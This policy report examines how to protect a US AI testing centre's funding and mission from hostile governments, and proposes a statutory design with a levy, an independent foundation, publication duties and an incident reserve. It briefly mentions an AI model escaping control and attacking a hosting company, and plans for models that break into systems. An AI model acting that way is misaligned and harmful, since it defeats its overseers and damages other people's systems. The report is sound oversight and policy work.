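Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows what happened to major reforms, including tax reform, farm subsidies, emissions trading and airline deregulation, after Congress passed them. He argues that the lasting ones replaced the old arrangement of interests around a policy with a new one. Airline deregulation is his clearest example of success. Kelman (2008) recounts in *How to sustain reforms* that Congress abolished the agency that had regulated the airlines, and new carriers entered the market and invested on the assumption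 that the rules would stay. Bringing back the old system would have meant rebuilding the agency and ruining companies that had invested on that assumption.

On the Niskanen Center podcast, Patashnik said that policies run into trouble when their benefits are spread thinly and their costs fall heavily on a few groups. He thought it was much harder to build a coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease than around pensions. AI testing has the same problem, since nobody can point to the attack that a test prevented. Patashnik also gave little weight to opinion polls taken when a law passes, and much more to organised groups, which read the details and keep lobbying. Large survey majorities for AI regulation might therefore do little to protect a testing body's budget five years later.

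He advises legislators who must make some programmes temporary to choose those whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal, such as dental care for pensioners. Programmes with scattered beneficiaries need to be permanent, or to last at least a decade. This is another reason to leave the duty to test models without an end date.

A large group of beneficiaries doesn't guarantee that a programme will survive. The expanded child tax credit of 2021 reached tens of millions of families, but Congress let it lapse after a year. The families had not organised to defend it, and few had made plans that depended on it continuing.

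### Who would object if the US centre closed?

The centre has more political support than one would expect from its budget. In 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation led a letter asking for more money for NIST. MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that about two dozen advocacy organisations, academic institutions and AI companies signed it. Dille reported that the technology industry group Chamber of Progress asked the incoming Congress in November 2026 to set federal AI safety standards.

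Companies benefit from the centre, which tests their models for security problems at public expense and is their main contact in government. But signing a letter takes little effort, and their support probably depends on the tests staying voluntary. A law that required fees or the publication of embarrassing results could turn some companies into opponents.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from President Trump's first administration, wants Congress to establish the centre in law and give it $50 million to $100 million a year. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also proposes that the centre evaluate models for national security risks, help other agencies adopt AI, report quarterly on competition with foreign rivals and oppose foreign rules that hurt American companies.

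It also proposes protecting the centre's mission "against political turnover", as every device in this report aims to do, but the hostile government it envisages is a Democratic one. It warns that a future president might give the centre work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and proposes that Congress forbid this by law, though it acknowledges that the centre has never done such work.

Supporters on the left fear the opposite redirection, in which a Republican government drops safety research and keeps the results secret. Both sides could accept a statute that required tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, since it would protect each from the other. A ban on one party's priorities would work less well, because it would give that party a reason to reopen the law.

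The centre has support from both parties in Congress. The committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, also said she would have backed his withdrawn amendment to authorise $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. Obernolte argued that the centre's work had become more urgent after an OpenAI model got out of control in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

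The same incident helped to produce the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which 26 members, seven of them Republicans, launched on 19 November (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). They plan to propose laws and to convene developers, independent experts and officials to brief members after serious incidents. The caucus is only 6% of the House and controls no money, but it gives the centre's supporters a way to organise before a budget vote. In the Senate, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee has published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

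The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also supported more resources. His backing may matter more than anyone else's while he holds the post, but he will probably leave when the president does.

| Supporter | What it wants from the centre | What might end its support |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Voluntary tests, one contact in government | Compulsory fees, damaging publications |
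| America First Policy Institute | Security testing, analysis of foreign rivals | A Democratic president changing the mission |
| Members of both parties | Tests and expert advice after incidents | A long period without incidents |
| The science adviser | Testing by experts on short "tours of duty" | A new president |

None of these supporters has made the kind of investment that Patashnik found behind lasting reforms. If the centre closed tomorrow, the companies would lose a convenience and the politicians would lose an argument. To gain stronger defenders, a founder would have to give outsiders something they would plan around. Banks and utilities might build their security procedures around the centre's warnings, and insurers might use its test results to price AI cover. The draft Great American AI Act would go further by creating a profession of auditors who need the centre's licence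 to work. These auditors would have an obvious reason to lobby for the centre, but they would also have a reason to lobby against stricter auditing.

The halt to publishing test results works against all of this, since nobody can come to rely on findings they never see.

### Britain's institute

Political supporters can slow a hostile government, and a second payer can keep some of the work going if those supporters lose. The best-funded candidate for second payer is Britain's AI Security Institute. The America First Policy Institute puts the British institute's total funding at more than $330 million, compared with $39 million for Singapore's institute, $36 million for Canada's and $30 million for the US centre. These totals are multi-year commitments. The US centre's annual budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute gets roughly $80 million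 a year.

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Labour kept the institute and gave it more money after winning the July 2024 election. Ministers talked that year about giving it a basis in law, but it still has none. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

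The British institute had no legal protection, but it survived a change of governing party and its budget grew, mostly because both parties wanted it. Its survival is weak evidence of how it would fare under a government that didn't want it.

The institute has also tried sharing costs. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences. The fund could survive a partner leaving, but it pays for outside research, not the institute's own testers.

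### The states and the federal override

American states are a closer back-up, but New York and California have set up offices to receive incident reports, not to test models.

Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws to the reconciliation bill that also cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not cancel those laws by itself.

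The draft Great American AI Act is milder because it would override state laws for only three years and include a statute for the US centre. A safety group still objected that the plan does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft would also renew the law on sharing cyber threat information until fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Business groups have been asking for a long renewal, so some might support the whole package to get it.

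The override has a serious flaw because it would suspend the state laws for three years, leaving them unavailable as a back-up if a hostile official cut the centre's staff, replaced its director or changed its purpose (routes 6 to 8). Congress could make the override conditional, so that state laws came back into force if the centre missed its minimum number of tests for a year. The Government Accountability Office could count the tests, since a commerce secretary who disliked the centre might not report a shortfall.

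State-funded testing of volunteered models would probably escape the override, though few states have the specialists.

### Donors

Private donors already fund a good deal of AI safety work. The largest has been Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Donors can provide money within weeks, without a vote, so they are well suited to funding work between a budget freeze and a court ruling.

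Private funders can also stop paying within weeks, faster than any government in the earlier cases stopped a programme. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, opened in February 2022 and had committed well over $100 million by September, much of it to work on AI and other catastrophic risks. In November his exchange collapsed and the fund's whole team resigned. Recipients lost grants they were expecting, and the lawyers handling the bankruptcy tried to recover money that some had already received.

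Donors can legally support testers inside government. The America First Policy Institute describes a programme under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and share the cost of their pay. A donor could fund the nonprofit's share. But a hostile agency head could end these assignments, and donor funding attracts suspicion. In 2023 critics complained that fellows paid with Open Philanthropy money were shaping AI policy in Congress. A government that wanted to discredit a testing body would mention who paid its staff.

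### What three payers are worth

Suppose three payers support a testing body, and each has a 30% chance of stopping during the next presidential term. If their decisions are independent, then:

chance that all three stop = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

That looks like excellent protection, but independence is a strong assumption. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a shared shock that makes all three stop together. To keep each payer's overall chance at 30%, its chance of stopping without the shock has to be 12.5%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Then:

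chance that all three stop = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2%

| Chance of a shared shock | One payer | Two payers | Three payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 9.0% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 21.3% | 20.2% |

If there is a 20% chance of a shock that stops all payers at once, a third payer hardly helps, and even a hundred payers could not bring the chance of losing all funding below 20%. Finding payers that don't fail together therefore matters more than finding many of them.

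A fall in the value of AI companies could shrink donors' fortunes, the proceeds of a levy on developers' revenue and California's income tax receipts in the same year. A change in political fashion could also affect several payers at once. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in the first half of 2025, under governments of opposite leanings. Neither government cut off the money, but the timing suggests that a foreign payer's priorities are less independent than its budget.

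Badly drafted rules can also make one payer's money depend on another's, as the funding floor does for the FDA's drug fees. A grant that only matches government money has the same effect.

The calculation also assumes that any one payer can keep the body going alone. If the three split a $26 million budget equally and the core team needs two of the three shares, the team fails whenever two payers stop. The chance of this is 21.6% if the payers are independent and 23.4% with the shared shock, so three partial payers are only a little better than a single full one.

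It would be safer for each payer to fund something complete, such as a small team that can test a model from start to finish. Three programmes of $26 million each would cost $78 million, slightly less than the $84 million estimate for doing everything in the AI Action Plan. They would duplicate some work, and a state or a donor might not find $26 million a year. But the duplication would let the public compare one programme's results with another's.

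Back-up payers can also make the main payer more likely to leave. Congress can more easily cut the budget for testing if it knows a charity will cover it. If having partners raised each payer's chance of stopping from 30% to 45%, the chance that all three stopped would rise from 2.7% to 9.1%, even if their decisions were independent. Donors can limit this effect by promising money only for a fixed period after a cut, such as one year, long enough to keep a team together while its supporters try to restore the budget.

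## A worked design tested against the known attacks

Every device has failed against at least one kind of attack, so a durable scheme would combine several. The scheme here is an illustration that nobody has proposed in this form, and it uses round figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

The design would cost $100 million a year, plus a one-time $50 million for an incident reserve. The US centre would remain the government's testing body, under a new statute. A new private nonprofit, called "the foundation" below, would also pay outside laboratories to test models.

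| Work | Millions of dollars a year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Core testing at the centre | 26 | Treasury, without a yearly vote |
| Standards, incident reports and other work at the centre | 48 | Half from annual appropriations, half from a levy |
| Outside testing through the foundation | 26 | Levy |

### Is $100 million the right size?

Published estimates fall above and below this figure. The Institute for Progress estimates that a fully equipped centre would cost $84 million a year, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates $67 million to $155 million for a larger one. The draft Great American AI Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would authorise $100 million a year.

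At the institute's cost per person, the centre's $74 million would pay for just over 160 people. Of these, 140 to 150 would be technical, which is within the range of 80 to 150 in the federation's plan. The centre would also have to be able to hire them. The House draft would make that easier by removing the limit of 15 on specialists NIST can appoint on special terms, and by letting the commerce secretary pay them up to the vice president's salary.

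The scheme leaves out setup costs, which the federation estimates at another $155 million to $275 million for its version, partly for a computing site secure enough to hold developers' models. The site could be small, with 128 to 512 advanced chips, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) likewise expects scarce experts and classified computing to be the main constraints at $100 million a year. Until Congress paid for a site, the centre would have to borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories.

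### The clauses

**The levy** uses the definition of a large developer shared by New York's law and the House draft, but it counts only revenue from AI, so a company with a big advertising business would not pay most of the bill.

> Each large frontier developer shall pay a share of $50 million a year equal to its share of all such developers' revenue from AI models. That revenue includes a fair part of the price of any product that contains an AI model. If the director sets no rate for a year, the previous year's rate applies.

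On revenue of $50 billion, the rate would be 0.1%. The director would set it by formal rule, since the EU's platform fees failed in court for lack of one. The centre would also need permission to keep the money, because federal agencies normally hand their receipts to the Treasury. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) offers a model in a short proviso that lets the International Trade Administration keep and use $12 million of its fees.

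**The core payment** arrives without a request, because the consumer bureau's director tried to starve his own agency by not asking.

> On the first day of each quarter the Treasury shall pay the centre $6.5 million, without apportionment and available until spent. The centre shall test at least 12 models a year and pay the foundation any money it has not obligated within 18 months.

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so 12 tests would cover two or three models from each. The last clause is the duty to spend. If a hostile head left the money unspent, it would go to testers outside the government's control.

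**The funding floor** works the same way.

> If Congress appropriates less than $24 million for the centre's other work, the Treasury shall hold the centre's share of the levy until Congress restores the money. The Treasury shall pay the foundation any levy money it has held for a year.

Unlike with the floor for drug-review fees, the developers would keep paying after a cut, and the foundation would grow.

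**The foundation** gets its legal existence from Congress, which Natcast lacked.

> The foundation is a private corporation and not an agency of the United States. The President shall appoint two of its nine trustees, and scientific societies named in this Act shall appoint the others. Only a court may remove a trustee, and only for misconduct.

It would have no power to compel a developer to do anything, which should help it stay outside the president's control.

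**Early commitments** protect its grants.

> The foundation shall commit each year's money to five-year grants within 120 days. It shall keep money not yet paid out at a bank that takes instructions only from the trustees.

If the foundation signs $26 million of five-year grants every year, five sets of grants eventually overlap, each paying out $5.2 million a year. If new money stopped, the four remaining sets would pay out $20.8 million in the next year, then $15.6 million, $10.4 million and $5.2 million, so some outside testing would continue for a full presidential term. To have that overlap from the start, the foundation would have to sign grants lasting one, two, three, four and five years all at once. These would cost $78 million, which would require a levy of about 0.2% in its first year.

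**The duty to publish** covers both the centre and the laboratories.

> Within 60 days of finishing a test, the tester shall publish its method and results. It may withhold only details that would help an attacker, and shall give Congress a written reason. Any person may sue to obtain an overdue report.

The House draft would keep information from companies confidential unless they agreed to release it. That reasonably protects trade secrets, but the law should say that test results don't count as company information. The right to sue also departs from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which expressly creates no such right for private parties. Even with a right to sue, a court could turn away someone the delay hadn't harmed, although in 1998 the Supreme Court let voters sue for campaign finance information that they argued the law entitled them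 to see.

**Review** carries no threat of closure.

> The National Academies shall report to Congress every three years on the quality of the tests. No duty or payment under this Act ends because a report is late or critical.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests a similar third-year review by GAO and the National Academies, but within a five-year authorisation that would later become permanent for core work. The scheme authorises core work permanently from the start. Powers over companies, such as compulsory incident reports, could still have end dates.

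**The reserve** sits with the foundation, so no federal official has to agree to open it.

> When a state AI office or the owner of an affected system reports that a developer has lost control of a model, or that a model has broken into a system, the foundation shall release $1 million within a day. The centre's director or the governor of an affected state may release up to $10 million more.

The statute should define the trigger because agencies can take years to do so. Khan points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. The House draft counts any loss of control over a frontier model, while New York requires that someone be hurt.

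State offices would also need to see the reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York has protected its own access by requiring developers that comply through an equivalent federal reporting rule to send the state a copy at the same time.

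The Treasury would fill the reserve once, with $50 million, and the levy would refill it. A $20 million refill would raise that year's levy rate to 0.14%.

**The second payer** would be a state such as California, acting under its own law, because Congress can't commit a state's money.

> If federal payments to the foundation fall by more than half in any year, the state shall pay it up to $26 million over the next 12 months.

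States are better placed to pay for tests than to run them, since even New York's oversight office is still new. The 12-month limit keeps Congress from treating the state as a permanent replacement. The Institute for Progress instead suggests a NIST Foundation, which the pending EPIC Act would create to take private money. The foundation could pay for fellowships, but it would be a poor backup if its donors were the companies being tested.

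### The eight routes

| Route | What the scheme stops | What it only delays | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose a cut | Any effect on $52 million of core and outside testing | Loss of the centre's levy money, which reaches the foundation a year later | A cut that Congress accepts to the $24 million annual part |
| 2. Let authority lapse | An end to core testing or the levy through inaction | The same loss of levy money | A deadlock over the annual part |
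| 3. Rescind by law | Easy recovery of money the foundation already holds | The end of outside testing, by about four years | Repeal of the levy and core payment by simple majority |
| 4. Impound | A pocket rescission of the core payment, which never expires | A Treasury refusal to pay, until a court rules | A pocket rescission of the annual part |
| 5. Cancel grants and contracts | Cancellation of the foundation's grants | – | The centre's own contracts, and a freeze on the foundation's bank account |
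| 6. Remove staff | – | The loss of testing, until unspent money reaches the foundation | The loss of the centre's experts |
| 7. Replace leaders | A takeover of the foundation, or a refusal of the core payment | – | A head who does the legal minimum |
| 8. Change the purpose | A lawful decision to stop testing or publishing | Unlawful secrecy, until a court rules | Tests that are easy to pass |

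The worst case is a party that holds the presidency and both chambers and repeals the levy and the core payment together. The centre would probably close. The foundation's existing grants and the state's pledge would still provide up to $46.8 million the following year and $15.6 million the year after. Supporters of testing would have until the next congressional election, and perhaps the next presidential one, to win the money back while some experienced testers were still at work.

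Removing staff is the hardest attack to stop. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information, the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. Such a move needs no change to the budget, and the scheme wouldn't prevent it. The centre would still have to publish 12 tests a year, with fewer people able to do them well.

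Staff cuts would do more damage if later laws relied on the centre. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the most capable models undergo a government test before release, with developers free to go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan objects that this rule would constrain developers least when the centre was most stretched. A hostile government could suspend the rule by leaving posts empty. Khan suggests a time-limited extension for late tests instead.

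### A plain budget line and an expiring tax

The comparison below uses two simpler ways to give the centre the same $100 million a year. One is an ordinary one-year appropriation. The other is a trust fund financed by a tax that ends after five years, and the centre can spend the money only if Congress approves it each year.

| Route | Annual budget line | Trust fund with an expiring tax |
|---|---|---|
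| 1. Propose a cut | Open if Congress agrees | Open if Congress agrees, though the tax continues |
| 2. Let authority lapse | Open every 1 October | Delayed: the balance outlasts the tax, if Congress allows spending |
| 3. Rescind by law | Partly open: only unspent money is at risk | Open: the balance is an obvious target |
| 4. Impound | Open, mainly for contracts not yet signed | Delayed: unspent money stays in the fund |
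| 5. Cancel grants and contracts | Open | Open, though the money may return to the fund |
| 6. Remove staff | Open, and unspent pay expires | Open, and unspent pay accumulates |
| 7. Replace leaders | Open | Open |
| 8. Change the purpose | Open if the wording is broad | Partly stopped if the purposes are narrow |

The annual line does better than the table suggests when Congress is friendly. The centre has received its money this way so far, and Congress can raise the amount in a single bill. But even friendly legislators often pass appropriations late, which leaves an agency on last year's budget.

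The trust fund mostly protects the money. Attacks by routes 5 to 7 could still stop the centre's work while the fund's balance grew, as the Nuclear Waste Fund's did.

### What the scheme costs its supporters

Accountability suffers most under this design. The appropriations committees would never vote on $76 million of the $100 million, and nobody elects the foundation's trustees. Justice Alito's objection to the consumer bureau applies here. GAO audits would help, as would the yearly report on budget, goals and results that the House draft requires. Congress could also repeal the whole law. If the scheme passed with only one party's votes, the other could fairly complain about how long the money lasted.

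Developers could still capture the testers, even though no developer can withhold its payment over a bad result. The companies know more about their models than the testers do, and Khan argues that whoever writes the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous. Khan's remedies are published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final say. The foundation needs similar rules, because its choice of grants would decide which testing methods grow. Khan also doubts that the country needs a private testing industry for about five developers, and thinks government testers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. That is a good argument for making the centre the larger of the two and keeping the outside testers for years when the government doesn't want the results.

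A minimum of 12 tests could also lead the centre to run cheap tests of minor models, and five-year grants could pay for methods that are useless by the third year. The foundation should therefore let laboratories change their methods, as long as they keep testing advanced models and publishing what they find. Congress would still have to correct anything it had written too narrowly, such as the computing threshold in the levy.

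Passing the law may be the biggest obstacle. Representative Jay Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment and, as Roll Call reported, another to lift a cap on the centre's technical experts. Both were much simpler than this scheme. UIDP, a network of universities and companies that work together on research, expected the House draft to be split into several bills, with a few provisions going into the annual defence bill. OpenAI has asked for more money and support for the centre, according to ABC News, but it might not support a compulsory levy.

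### If Congress will accept only two features

The two parts to keep are the duty to test and publish, and the foundation with its five-year grants. The duty addresses the problem at the centre, which kept its appropriation but stopped publishing test results. At the consumer bureau, the work that the law specifically required resumed first. The duty adds little to the budget, and at least one Republican senator has already asked for publication to resume.

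The foundation covers cases a duty can't, where a government obeys the law badly or removes the people who could obey it well. It could start with a single appropriation of $26 million. Spread over five years, that would employ about eleven people at the Institute for Progress's cost per person, enough for one small team that a later government could not dismiss. Congress could build on the EPIC Act, provided it gave the new body independent trustees and let it pay for tests outside NIST.

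The permanent core payment is the closest alternative. It would protect far more staff in a deadlock, but scorekeepers would count at least $260 million of new spending over ten years, and a simple majority could repeal it. It would also go to a centre whose leaders the government can replace. The levy would turn some of the centre's corporate supporters into opponents, and the reserve would be hard to defend in its quiet years.

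Under the smaller law, Congress could still cut the centre's own budget in any year. If it stopped funding the centre, the duty to test would have little practical effect, and only the eleven outside testers would remain.
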